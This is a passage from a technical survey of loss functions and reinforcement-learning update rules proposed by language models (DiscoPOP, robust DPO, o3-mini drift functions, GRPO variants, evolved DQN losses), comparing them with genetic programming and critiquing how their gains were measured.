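Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) assumes that a share ε of the labels is flipped. It weights the DPO loss for the recorded order by 1 − ε and the loss for the reverse order by ε, then adds them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, March 2024) shows that this sum does not equal the clean loss on average. Its robust DPO subtracts the reverse-order loss instead of adding it, which removes the bias. The paper also proves that, for a simplified type of policy, flipped labels multiply the bound on the policy's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 5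 if 40% are.

In the gradient, DPO gives each pair the weight σ(−x), conservative DPO gives it σ(−x) − ε, and robust DPO gives it σ(−x) + ε/(1 − 2ε). Conservative DPO therefore stops increasing x once σ(−x) has fallen to ε, while robust DPO never stops. In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, DPO got worse at high noise levels, and robust DPO performed better than both DPO and conservative DPO.

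In proposal 10 of the printed run, GPT-4 tried a loss close to conservative DPO, which it called label smoothing, but it set the weights wrongly. The code gives the recorded order a weight of 0.45 and the reverse order 0.55. This is conservative DPO with ε = 0.55, which trains the policy to favour the rejected answers slightly. The very low fitness of 6.425 therefore reflects this error and does not show that label smoothing works badly.

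Bounded losses deal with wrong labels in another way. The Savage loss can't exceed 1, so its gradient fades for pairs that are badly misranked. A symmetric loss, for which f(x) + f(−x) is a constant c, goes further. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, its average is

(1 − ε) · f(x) + ε · f(−x) = (1 − 2ε) · f(x) + εc

For any ε below one half, this has the same minimum as f, so the user doesn't need to know ε. *On Symmetric Losses* applied this idea to preference training in May 2025. DiscoPOP's loss is neither bounded nor symmetric, because it grows without limit as x becomes more negative, and f(x) + f(−x) is 1.69 at zero but 2.26 at x = 2.

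Other methods adjust the weight of individual pairs. *ROPO* (April 2024) weakens the gradients of uncertain pairs and filters out pairs that appear mislabelled. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (July 2024) adds a parameter that controls how much different pairs count. *FocalPO* (January 2025) reverses the focal loss, a computer vision method that concentrates on difficult examples. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(x), so that correctly ranked pairs count for more. GPT-4 had also proposed a focal loss, but one that kept the original emphasis on difficult examples.

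### More weight for correctly ranked pairs

*FocalPO* is the loss most similar to PADLL and DiscoPOP. Away from zero, DiscoPOP's steeper exponential part gives correctly ranked pairs up to twice the gradient they get under DPO, while misranked pairs get the same gradient as under DPO. PADLL reaches a similar balance by halving the gradient of misranked pairs instead.

The table gives the gradient weights for four values of x. The last column is the weight at −0.5 divided by the weight at 0.5. This ratio is the most useful column because the optimiser largely cancels differences in overall scale. The values use ε = 0.1 for the two DPO variants and, as an illustration, γ = 0.5 for *FocalPO*.

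| Loss | Date | x = −2 | x = −0.5 | x = 0.5 | x = 2 | Misranked / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | 2008 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.65 |
| DPO | 2023 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.65 |
| Conservative DPO | 2023 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Robust DPO | March 2024 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.49 |
| PADLL | June 2024 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| DiscoPOP | June 2024 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
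| *FocalPO* | January 2025 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

DPO gives the misranked pair 1.65 times the weight of the correctly ranked one. PADLL, DiscoPOP and *FocalPO* weight the two almost equally or give more weight to the correctly ranked pair. *FocalPO* has a small negative weight at x = −2, so training pushes such a pair further in the wrong direction if it differentiates the printed formula as a whole. DiscoPOP also has a slope in the wrong direction, but the one in *FocalPO* affects only badly misranked pairs, not the start of training.

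The losses differ more on heavily misranked pairs. The Savage loss and *FocalPO* give almost no weight to a pair at x = −5, which protects against gross labelling errors. PADLL still gives it a weight of 0.45, and DiscoPOP 0.99. PADLL therefore protects only mildly against wrong labels, and DiscoPOP offers little protection beyond the dip near zero.

The ratio in the last column also correlates with one of the held-out results, the AlpacaEval win rate. The ratio is about 0.85 for AQL, 0.93 for AQFL (if the batch value is near zero), 1.74 for DBAQL in its DPO-like state and 2.31 for CELL. PFL favours misranked pairs far more strongly than any of these. The four losses with a ratio near or below 1 have the four highest AlpacaEval win rates of the seven. The rank correlation between a low ratio and a high win rate is 0.89 on AlpacaEval but only 0.46 on the summarisation task.

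This pattern is worth testing, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from seven selected losses with one training run each, and the comparison was made after the results were known. SLiC also contradicts the pattern, because its hinge loss gives both pairs the same weight, a ratio of 1, yet its AlpacaEval win rate was slightly below DPO's. Some support comes from *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), which evolved losses for simulated robots without using a language model. It found that the best losses keep training on a pair well after the chosen behaviour has become the more probable one.

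### A new formula, family or principle?

DiscoPOP and PADLL are probably new in the sense that nobody had published the same functions before, since neither matches any of the earlier losses compared here. This standard is easy to meet, because anyone can produce an unpublished formula by averaging two known losses, as CELL does.

A new family would need a common structure that generates further losses and lets one derive their properties, as Tang and colleagues' two conditions do. Six of the seven losses combine two standard losses, and the seventh, PADLL, rescales one. In most of the seven, the new element is a weight that changes during training. One could build a family of such mixtures, but Lu and colleagues did not define one or work out when its members are calibrated. Of the three losses that use batch statistics, two barely depend on those statistics: AQL because of its scaling,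 and DBAQL when the variance is large.

A new principle would explain why a loss works and predict the effect of changing it. Robust DPO and the symmetric losses each have one. In Robust DPO, the correction follows from the assumed error rate. For the discovered losses, the best candidate for a new principle is the extra relative weight on correctly ranked pairs. PADLL and DiscoPOP had this feature seven months before *FocalPO*, but nobody had asked for it or isolated its effect. *FocalPO* made it an explicit aim and set its strength with a parameter γ, where γ = 0 gives plain DPO.

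## What have language models proposed for policy-gradient and value-based learning?

Since 2025, language models have proposed drift functions, rules that turn rewards into advantages, losses for the value function, optimisers, and whole update rules, mostly for policy-gradient methods. Reinforcement learning has more parts to search over than preference optimization. It also has the agent collect its own data, so a bad update worsens the data that the next update learns from, whereas a preference loss trains on a fixed dataset.

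### Where o3-mini won and lost

Goldie and colleagues reused the DiscoPOP loop with few changes, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the proposer, and compared it with other ways of learning part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The main alternative was black-box learning, which trains a neural network to serve as the drift function or the optimiser. The remaining methods use distillation, which copies the trained network's behaviour into a second network or a formula. Distillation needs no further agent training because it uses made-up inputs.

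The researchers ran most searches twice, once on the simulated robot Ant and once on four small arcade games from the MinAtar suite. They tested the best candidate from each search on ten tasks: the four games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and the survival game Craftax-Classic. Each test used 16 random seeds, but each search ran only once per training setting. The results therefore measure each tested algorithm's performance fairly precisely but provide very little evidence of how well another search would do.

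| Part to be learned | Warm start | Result of the language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's drift function | PPO | Lowest score on the training tasks, highest on other tasks |
| Optimiser with 8 inputs | SGD | Highest score on both |
| OPEN, an optimiser with 13 inputs | SGD | Failed on both |
| OPEN with a memory | Adam | Better than the black-box network on other tasks |
| LPG, a policy update rule | None | Not attempted |

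SGD (stochastic gradient descent) takes a step whose size is the gradient multiplied by a learning rate. Adam also uses running averages of the gradient and its square.

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) is a network that replaces the usual update of the policy and the value function. Among other things, it uses a vector for each state and has to learn what that vector means during training. Goldie and colleagues left the language model out of this comparison because no published formula does the same job, so they had nothing to put in the first prompt.

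### Two replacements for PPO's clipping

For the drift function, o3-mini received the probability ratio r, the advantage A and PPO's constant ε. The prompt also spelled out Kuba and colleagues' conditions for a valid drift function. The best function from the Ant search is

- |A| · (log r − ε)² if A > 0 and log r > ε,
- |A| · (−log r − ε)² if A < 0 and log r < −ε,
- and 0 otherwise.

The best function from the MinAtar search uses x = log(r)/ε and is

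max( 0, A · (x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)) )

The next table compares the penalties at ε = 0.2, the value in all the experiments.

| r | A | PPO | Ant function | MinAtar function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 4.06 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

The value in the bottom right corner would be zero for any negative advantage. The bracket in the MinAtar function is never negative, so a negative advantage makes the product negative or zero, and the maximum then sets it to zero. The function therefore drops the penalty for every action with a negative advantage.

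The agent maximises r · A minus the drift, so the ratio r stops changing where the slope of the drift equals A. With A = 1, PPO stops the ratio from rising at 1.2. The MinAtar function stops it at about 1.19 and pushes it back if it goes further. The slope of the Ant function, 2(log r − 0.2)/r, peaks at 0.60 when r is 3.3. Because this is below 1, the function slows the rise of the ratio but never stops it. When the advantage is negative, PPO stops the ratio from falling at 0.8 and the Ant function stops it at about 0.61, while the MinAtar function does not stop it at any point.

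Leaving the gradient unlimited is less dangerous for bad actions than for good ones. The gradient of r with respect to the action's log-probability is r itself, so for a bad action, an undamped gradient has halved by the time r falls to 0.5. For a good action, the same factor makes an undamped gradient grow as r rises. The Ant function roughly cancels this growth. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability stays between 1.0 and 1.22 times its initial size for all ratios from 1 to 3.

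Both functions meet the formal conditions for a drift, but so would a penalty of zero everywhere. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the objective without clipping or penalty did worse than a random policy. So meeting the conditions doesn't show how well a penalty protects an agent that takes a few noisy steps.

Goldie and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the functions' similarity to PPO. The formulas only partly support this, since each function has a hard limit on one side and none on the other. It is also unclear how much the search contributed. In the sample conversation, PPO has a fitness of 0.9697 on Ant. The first proposal from o3-mini crashed because it applied Python's "and" to whole arrays. The corrected version scored 0.9752, 0.6% higher than PPO, and the next two proposals scored 0.9406 and 0.6298. The paper prints the corrected version as the best function from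 Ant, but o3-mini wrote it before receiving a score for any of its own proposals.

The proposal that scored 0.6298 satisfies every condition in the prompt but fails because its penalty, |A| · (1 − exp(−((r − 1)/ε)⁴)), rises steeply and then levels off at |A|. For A = 1, it holds the ratio near 1.07, a much tighter limit than PPO's. But if a noisy step carries the ratio past about 1.3, the penalty is almost flat and no longer limits how far the policy moves.

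### Optimisers with few inputs and with many

The optimiser with eight inputs sees a parameter, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. From the Ant search came the step

learning rate · s · (g + 0.7 · m₁ + 0.3 · m₂)

where g is the gradient, m₁ and m₂ are two of the running averages, and s is 1.05 if the gradient and the weighted average have the same sign and 0.95 otherwise. When the gradient is steady, both averages equal g and the step is 2.1 times as large as SGD's. The result is in effect SGD with momentum and a doubled learning rate.

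The language model clearly beat the other methods, but the comparison was uneven. The black-box optimisers failed to learn on Ant at all, so the optimisers distilled from them were bad too. The language model's optimisers also used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for SGD separately in every test environment, which Goldie and colleagues compare to a small amount of testing on the target task. They add that o3-mini's training text covers gradient-based optimisation well and that all eight inputs are easy to understand.

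OPEN adds inputs that describe the state of training, such as how deep in the network a parameter lies, how far training has progressed, and how dormant a neuron is. Black-box learning can use all of them, but many of the language model's proposals crashed, even though the prompt explained each input. Goldie and colleagues conclude that the model was unable to use the additional inputs correctly.

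The printed code shows how bad the mistakes were. The best function from Ant multiplies each step by 1 minus the layer's depth. The prompt defines the depth of the last layer as 1, so that layer never changes. The function then divides by the dormancy value plus 0.0000001. This value is 0 for a neuron that contributes nothing to its layer, and the division multiplies such a neuron's steps by ten million. (The example in the prompt also divides by the dormancy, so o3-mini may have taken the idea from there.)

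The function from MinAtar avoids this division but adds random noise that it does not scale by the learning rate. The noise's standard deviation starts at 0.005 and shrinks steadily to zero. With the paper's settings, MinAtar training takes about 39,000 steps. Over that many steps, the noise alone would move each parameter by about 0.57 if nothing pulled the parameters back, which is a lot for a network with 64-unit layers.

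The version of OPEN with a memory did better because its search started from Adam. The best candidate appeared early and stayed close to Adam, and later attempts to use more of the inputs performed much worse. The researchers recommend language-model proposals when an algorithm has few, understandable inputs, a good starting point exists, and users can tune the result on their own task. They expect black-box learning to score higher on the training tasks, especially with a large budget.

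### Update rules without a value function

Sygkounas and colleagues gave the language model much more freedom. Their population search bans actor-critic structures and temporal-difference errors, but otherwise fixes only the network that chooses the actions, the Adam optimiser and the budget of environment steps.

The search draws the first parent with a probability proportional to exp(τF), where F is the candidate's fitness and τ is a constant that has no connection with DiscoPOP's. If τ were 5, a rule with a fitness of 0.6 would be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4. The second parent comes from the same formula, with the half-and-half mixture of fitness and code difference in place of F. Using only one half of this mixture lowered the final fitness to about 0.50 in one case and 0.56 in the other. (The paper's description of the two cases contradicts its own formula, so it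 is unclear which is which.)

The program scores each candidate on 25 training runs, with five seeds for each of five tasks. It takes the highest evaluation return that each run reached at any time, averages these over the seeds, rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1, and then averages over the tasks. The upper end of the scale is typically the return at which users regard a task as solved. A rule that solved three tasks and achieved nothing on the other two would score 0.6, slightly below the final fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2. The researchers dropped the much weaker rules from Claude 4.5 Opus and studied the best rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 runs.

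Both of these rules learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The first, CG-FPD, works as follows:

1. It draws many short sequences of actions, centred on what the policy would currently do.
2. A learned model predicts where each sequence leads and what rewards it brings.
3. Each sequence gets a score for high predicted rewards, for a low risk of ending the episode and for consistent predictions.
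4. For a few rounds, the rule draws new sequences near the best ones. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard planning technique.
5. It averages the first actions of the sequences, giving more weight to those with high scores, and trains the policy to imitate the result.

Keeping only the first action limits the effect of prediction errors, which accumulate over a sequence. This rule also uses cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, both of which the prompt had forbidden.

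The second rule, DF-CWP-CP, uses a learned model to predict a few steps ahead under the current policy, then improves the policy by sending gradients back through the model. Separate outputs estimate the reliability of the predicted next state, reward and end of the episode. The rule multiplies the three estimates to weight each step, so reliabilities of 0.9 each give a weight of 0.73, and steps with a low weight count for less. The rule also rewards situations in which the agent's actions make a difference, which gives the agent something to learn from when rewards are rare. It maximises a discounted average of predicted rewards over a few steps, with the value at each step squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. The paper says this quantity is not a return, but it is close to a short-term return.

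The table compares the two rules with the best of four standard algorithms on each task. The search used only the first five tasks. A2C is an older actor-critic method. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. SAC (soft actor-critic) combines a policy with two learned value functions and rewards the policy for staying random.

| Task | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
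| CartPole | 500 (PPO, A2C, DQN) | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −128.1 ± 44.6 (PPO) | −105.8 ± 10.5 | −108.7 ± 7.3 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 ± 0.1 (DQN) | −90.6 ± 5.9 | −78.7 ± 8.7 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 ± 4.1 (DQN) | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 260.6 ± 19.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,989 ± 2,668 (SAC) | 2,408 ± 312 | 2,104 ± 247 |
| Reacher | −2.05 ± 0.19 (SAC) | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −5.43 ± 0.44 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 ± 29.2 (PPO) | 247.5 ± 35.5 | 219.8 ± 32.3 |
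| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 (PPO, A2C, SAC) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 ± 252 (SAC) | 1,604 ± 147 | 1,298 ± 63 |
| Pusher | −25.50 ± 0.32 (PPO, SAC) | −27.23 ± 0.86 | −39.88 ± 0.92 |

Both rules more than doubled the return of the best standard algorithm on Swimmer, their only large win. They also did better on MountainCar, although PPO's results there vary widely. SAC was far ahead on Walker2d and about twice as good on HalfCheetah, and the HalfCheetah result understates the gap. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used open-source version of SAC that reached 11,002 on HalfCheetah, 4.6 times the return of CG-FPD.

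### Best checkpoints and late tuning

The scoring method also favours the evolved rules. The program evaluates the policy every 5,000 steps, so a run of a million steps has 200 evaluations, and only the highest one counts. Suppose two rules both have an average return of 200, with standard deviations of 10 and 50 across evaluations. If the evaluations are independent, the best of 100 is about 225 for the first rule and 325 for the second. Selection over ten generations therefore favoured rules that reach a high return at some point in training, whether or not the agent sustains it.

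The learning curves fit this, since both rules often reached a high return and then lost it before the end of training. For the final table, the researchers tested the best checkpoint of each run on 100 new episodes, which removes most of the advantage a checkpoint gets from scoring well by chance. They scored the standard algorithms in the same way. But unlike the two rules, PPO and SAC had not been selected for high peak returns. A user who keeps the policy from the end of training would also see lower returns than those in the table.

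Tuning gave the evolved rules a second advantage. After the search, the researchers ran random trials of different constants and reported the result for each task with the best constants they found. The paper does not describe tuning the standard algorithms this way. The researchers also tuned the rules on the five tasks that the search had not used, so those tasks were not fully held out. A fair comparison would give PPO and SAC the same number of random trials.

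One experiment restored a forbidden mechanism by adding a value function, trained with temporal-difference errors, to the planner of CG-FPD. The peak return fell from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, from −106 to −122 on MountainCar and from −2.67 to −3.27 on Reacher, but the results varied less between seeds. The researchers conclude that the value estimates bias the planning but also stabilise it. Because these figures are peak returns, the value function might compare more favourably on returns at the end of training.

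### Variants of GRPO for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses relatives of PPO, and here the search of Xia and colleagues is the most detailed example. Their starting point, GRPO, has no value function and computes each answer's advantage within its group as

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a correct answer already gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer.

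These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO applies to each token. *EvoTrainer* (2026) gives a typical version, which clips the probability ratio at 0.80 and 1.27, adds a weak KL penalty and averages over the tokens of each answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts all such methods by whether they change the probability side of the objective or the reward side. A new drift function changes the probability side, while the best algorithms from Xia and colleagues' search mainly change the reward side, because they alter how rewards become advantages.

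One of these is AV-GRPO, which raised the overall score from 47.8 to 50.9. Its main idea is to replace the measured standard deviation with an "analytic" one:

√( mean of R² − (mean of R)² )

This expression equals the standard deviation, as expanding the square in the usual definition shows. AV-GRPO differs from GRPO here only in setting a lower limit for the result. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case all advantages are also zero, or at least 0.331. The limit can matter only if it is higher than 0.331 or if other rewards, such as one for format, create smaller differences. The idea did change the calculation used by AV-GRPO's direct parent, which divided by a standard deviation for the whole batch. The improvement over GRPO must come from elsewhere, possibly from AV-GRPO's stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, its weaker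 incentive for random output, or chance. Xia and colleagues credit the set of changes as a whole.

The next step, VM-AV-GRPO, corrects a real weakness, which is that answers with an invalid format can lower the mean reward so much that training reinforces wrong answers. Suppose that four of eight answers are invalid and earn −1, three are valid but wrong and earn 0, and one is correct and earns 1. The mean is −0.375, so each wrong answer gets a positive advantage of 0.54 and training makes it more likely. VM-AV-GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the valid answers only and gives every invalid answer a fixed negative advantage. Ignoring a small smoothing term, the wrong answers now get −0.58 and the correct one 1.73. The rule also divides the negative advantage of a valid answer by its relative length, so a wrong answer of twice the average length gets half the penalty.

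VM-AV-GRPO scored 52.5, the best result of the search and 4.6 points above GRPO. Most of the gain comes from six problems. AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, counts for a fifth of the overall score, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 of the 30 problems and GRPO solved 8, a difference that contributes 3.3 of the 4.6 points. VM-AV-GRPO also solved one more problem than GRPO from the previous year's competition, which contributes another 0.7.

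About two dozen of the 63 variants scored higher than GRPO, and the median score, close to 47, is slightly below GRPO's. Xia and colleagues report one score per variant, on the same tests that guided the search. If all 63 variants were exactly as good as GRPO and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still be expected to lead GRPO by about 4.7 points. Nobody has measured the actual variation. Training GRPO and VM-AV-GRPO several times each and testing them on other problems would show whether VM-AV-GRPO is better.

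The search also produced failures. GCE-GRPO scored 14.1 and solved no problems in either AIME competition. SA-GRPO, which divided by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation, scored 34.5.

Other variants deal with groups in which every answer is wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing because all advantages are zero. FA-GRPO gives these answers fixed advantages of −0.5, or −2 if the format is also invalid, and scored 49.9. But penalizing all the wrong answers equally gives the model no information about what to do instead. FA-GRPO's successor, DFR-GRPO, compares the wrong answers with one another by how uncertain the model was about their tokens, and scored slightly lower, at 49.0.

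When the researchers asked for shorter answers, the best variant was DACE-GRPO. It rewards brevity only in correct answers and multiplies this reward by the share of answers in the group that are correct, so brevity counts for less on questions the model often gets wrong. Answers became 29% shorter on average, from 474 words to 336, and the score rose to 51.7. A similar variant, DCBE-GRPO, used the square of that share. Its answers became a third longer and its score fell to 27.8. The two variants also differ in how they measure length and control randomness, so it isn't clear which difference caused the failure.

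### Losses for value functions

Few examples are value-based. Goldie and colleagues changed parts of PPO, Sygkounas and colleagues banned Q-learning, and GRPO has no value function. A related paper, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), used AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the proposer, to rewrite algorithms that learn to play games against opponents. It scored each algorithm by how little a perfect opponent could exploit the resulting strategy. These algorithms minimise regret or build a population of strategies, so they aren't Q-learning either.

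Li and colleagues ran the only detailed test on Q-learning with a neural network. Their system searches for variants of SAC, PPO and DQN, and divides each algorithm into five parts: observation processing, the target or advantage, the value loss, the policy objective, and exploration. At first, the language model changes one part at a time. The system gives priority to parts whose changes have helped so far, with a bonus for parts it has rarely tried. Later, the language model may change several parts at once. Li and colleagues do not name the model.

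Testing candidates in three increasingly long stages saves compute. Every candidate trains for 50,000 steps with one seed, the promising ones for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five for a million steps with three seeds. This takes about 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates, compared with about 1,330 to train them all fully. However, the first stage rejects algorithms that start slowly but would do well later.

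For DQN, only three of the five parts could really change. The policy part is fixed, because the agent simply picks the action with the highest value, and the target remained the standard one. On three of the four tasks, the winning program replaced the squared temporal-difference error with a robust loss. The best-known loss of this type is the Huber loss:

- δ²/2 if |δ| ≤ κ,
- κ · (|δ| − κ/2) otherwise.

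With κ = 1, an error of 0.5 has the same gradient as under δ²/2, but an error of 20 has a gradient of 1 instead of 20, so one very wrong estimate can't dominate the update. This helps because the targets come from the network's own estimates, which are often wrong early in training. The original DQN already clipped the error in an equivalent way in 2015.

All five winning PPO programs and 16 of the 17 for SAC contain the same change to the value function's loss. In nine of the SAC programs, κ follows the typical size of recent errors, so it adjusts to the scale of the rewards. Many SAC programs also changed the target. Standard SAC uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid overestimation, so if the estimates are 10 and 14, the target uses 10. The evolved programs mix the minimum with the mean, which is 12 here, and change the weights during training. For walking robots they start near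 the mean and move towards the minimum, and for robot arms and driving they do the reverse.

The evolved programs beat their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 32% for DQN, 84% for PPO and 40% for SAC. However, the DQN baseline was weak compared with the plain DQN in Sygkounas and colleagues' tests.

| Task | DQN before the search | DQN after the search | Plain DQN, best checkpoint (Sygkounas and colleagues) |
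|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 330.2 | 451.2 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | −200.0 | −144.9 | −147.8 |
| LunarLander | 66.9 | 174.6 | 250.1 |
| Acrobot | −91.2 | −87.0 | −61.9 |

The comparison is not exact because the last column uses the best checkpoint, which raises its scores. Still, the evolved DQN does clearly worse than an ordinary one on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used SAC's settings for PPO and DQN without adjusting them, so some of the gain may come from making up for poor settings.

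To test this for SAC, they repeated the search on nine of the tasks, starting from stronger open-source programs. The median gain on those nine fell from 20% to 2.6%. On HalfCheetah the return rose from 11,002 to 11,065, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Three tasks still improved by 20% or more.

The final selection adds a bias because the system reports the best of five finalists, apparently using the same three runs that it used to choose that finalist. If all five were only as good as the starting program, the best of them would still beat it in five of six cases. The chance of nine wins out of nine would then be 19%, so the results from the stronger starting programs are weak evidence of a general improvement. The chance of 26 wins out of 26 would be below 1%, so luck alone does not explain the gains over the weaker starting programs.

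Some of the most impressive figures also depend on single runs. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it, the average return rose by a factor of 141, from 6.8 to 964.7. The three runs in this average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The evolved program therefore solved the task in one of three runs, while the starting program never came close to solving it.

Tests on other tasks are more encouraging. Li and colleagues ran four of the evolved SAC programs on nine walking and running tasks, including the one each had evolved on. Three programs beat the baseline on six or seven of the eight tasks new to them, but the fourth did so on only two. The fourth program changes its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, while one of the programs that transferred well uses the fraction of training completed.

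## How does this differ from genetic programming?

Genetic programming produced new reinforcement-learning losses without a language model three years before DiscoPOP. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) used it to evolve losses for deep Q-learning. The best known of these losses, DQNReg, adds one short term to the squared temporal-difference error.

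### Evolving a loss as a graph

The search represents a loss as a graph of up to 20 operations, chosen from a list of about two dozen, such as addition, the maximum, the logarithm and a neural network applied to a state. Each operation accepts and returns only certain types of data (a state, an action, a number, a list). The output of the last operation is the loss.

The search keeps a population of 300 losses and repeats these steps:

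1. It draws 25 losses at random and picks the one with the highest score as the parent.
2. It replaces one operation of the parent with a random operation, whose inputs it also draws at random. In 5% of cases it builds a completely random loss instead.
3. It scores the new loss, unless a cheap test rejects it.
4. It adds the new loss to the population and removes the oldest one.

Because of quick tests, most new losses never need training on the harder tasks. A loss fails at once if it isn't a single number or doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The program then computes the loss for ten random inputs and compares the results with those of all earlier losses. By the end of a run, about 70% of new losses matched an earlier one, so the program reused the old score. It used each of the others to train an agent briefly on CartPole, an easy pole-balancing task, and about 40% of them failed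 there. At these rates, 18 of every 100 new losses go on to the harder tasks.

Duplicates still enter the population, because a graph can contain operations that don't affect its output yet. Later edits can change these unused operations without lowering the score and eventually connect them to the output.

One run used 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 losses, or about one processor-hour per loss. When Co-Reyes and colleagues started from random graphs and trained on two tasks, the search found the standard temporal-difference loss. When they trained on CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor γ. The search rediscovered the loss through random edits, without using published papers, although the researchers had supplied the networks and operations that the formula needs. Starting from the standard loss raised the final training score by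 40%.

### What DQNReg does

The formula of DQNReg is

δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

The extra term pushes the estimated values down. Its exact effect becomes clear if one writes δ as the difference between Q and the target Y and completes the square:

(Q − Y)² + 0.1 · Q = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1 · Y − 0.0025

The target comes from a separate copy of the network that receives no gradient, so the last two terms don't affect training. DQNReg therefore trains exactly as the ordinary loss would if 0.05 were subtracted from the reward at every step.

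Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute DQNReg's success to its lower value estimates, because Q-learning tends to overestimate. They also observe that these estimates stay well below the true values and never converge to them. The per-step penalty explains this gap, which should be 1.0 with 20 steps left and no discounting. The penalty probably also helps because many of the training tasks give a reward only at the goal, and a small penalty per step makes actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones.

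DQNReg scored 3.907 out of 4 across the four training tasks, while the ordinary loss scored 2.28. Raising DQNReg's factor from 0.1 to 0.2 gave a score of 3.905, and raising it to 1 gave 2.8. DQNReg's lead over the ordinary loss is much more convincing than DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 points on a ten-point scale. It also carried over to other tasks, and DQNReg beat DQN and a common variant of it in 15 of 16 environments, according to *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020). The search itself was less reliable, since only four of ten runs reached the top score, and two of those found DQNReg.

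### One loss, changed in two ways

For example, the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−βρ)), can be written as a graph that multiplies β by ρ, changes the sign, applies the exponential function, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The table shows how five single random edits could each change the loss.

| Random edit | New loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm becomes absolute value | 1 + e^(−βρ) | Trains like the exponential loss |
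| Addition becomes maximum | max(0, −βρ) | Stops training on a pair once ρ is positive |
| Multiplication becomes addition | log(1 + e^(−β−ρ)) | Nearly DPO with β = 1 |
| Exponential becomes absolute value | log(1 + β·\|ρ\|) | Lowest at ρ = 0, so the model never changes |
| Input ρ becomes β | A constant | No gradient, so the program rejects it before training |

Three of these edits give usable losses, including one classic loss. I chose the edits to show the range of outcomes, so the share that give usable losses doesn't indicate how often such edits work.

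GPT-4 revised the same loss in proposals 3 to 5 of the printed DiscoPOP run. It added the hinge loss, adjusted the weights of the two parts, and then replaced those weights with 1 − σ(ρ) and σ(ρ), which always add up to 1. The last step changed both weights together for a common purpose, whereas the random edits of genetic programming would need several steps to get the same result. Either each intermediate loss would have to survive selection, or the pieces would have to form by chance among the unused operations. However, coherent changes don't always produce a good loss, and this one scored well below DPO.

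### What changes when a language model makes the edits

The table compares the two searches.

| | Evolved graphs (DQNReg) | GPT-4 (DiscoPOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses tried | About 20,000 | About 100 |
| Size of one change | One operation | Anything up to the whole loss |
| Valid code | Ensured by the types | 14 of 18 in the printed run |
| Average training per loss | About 1 processor-hour | 4 GPU-hours |
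| Limits of the search | The list of operations | What the model tends to write |

The graph search gets valid programs by allowing only a small language, whereas a language model writes ordinary code, some of which fails. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), a model reads several parent programs and writes a new one. It wrote 10,000 Python programs for simulated walking machines. Not all were valid, so the paper reports the share of valid programs as a separate result.

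The most important difference is that genetic programming tests far more candidates. DiscoPOP's search took about 400 GPU-hours, or about 4 per loss. At that rate, the 20,000 losses in the DQNReg search would take 80,000 GPU-hours, and the 30,000 functions in the Lion search would take 120,000. These figures don't measure how efficient the two methods are, because the searches had different targets and DQNReg improved on its starting point far more than DiscoPOP did.

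Neither genetic programming nor a language model guarantees diversity. The program ranked 11,146th in the DQNReg search still scored 3.846, which suggests that much of the run was spent on variants of about equal quality. Four of the five best losses were DQNReg itself or differed from it only in terms that have no gradient. The duplicate test missed these copies because it compares outputs, which those terms change. Gu and colleagues found that a language model used as a proposer also keeps returning to a pattern that scores well.

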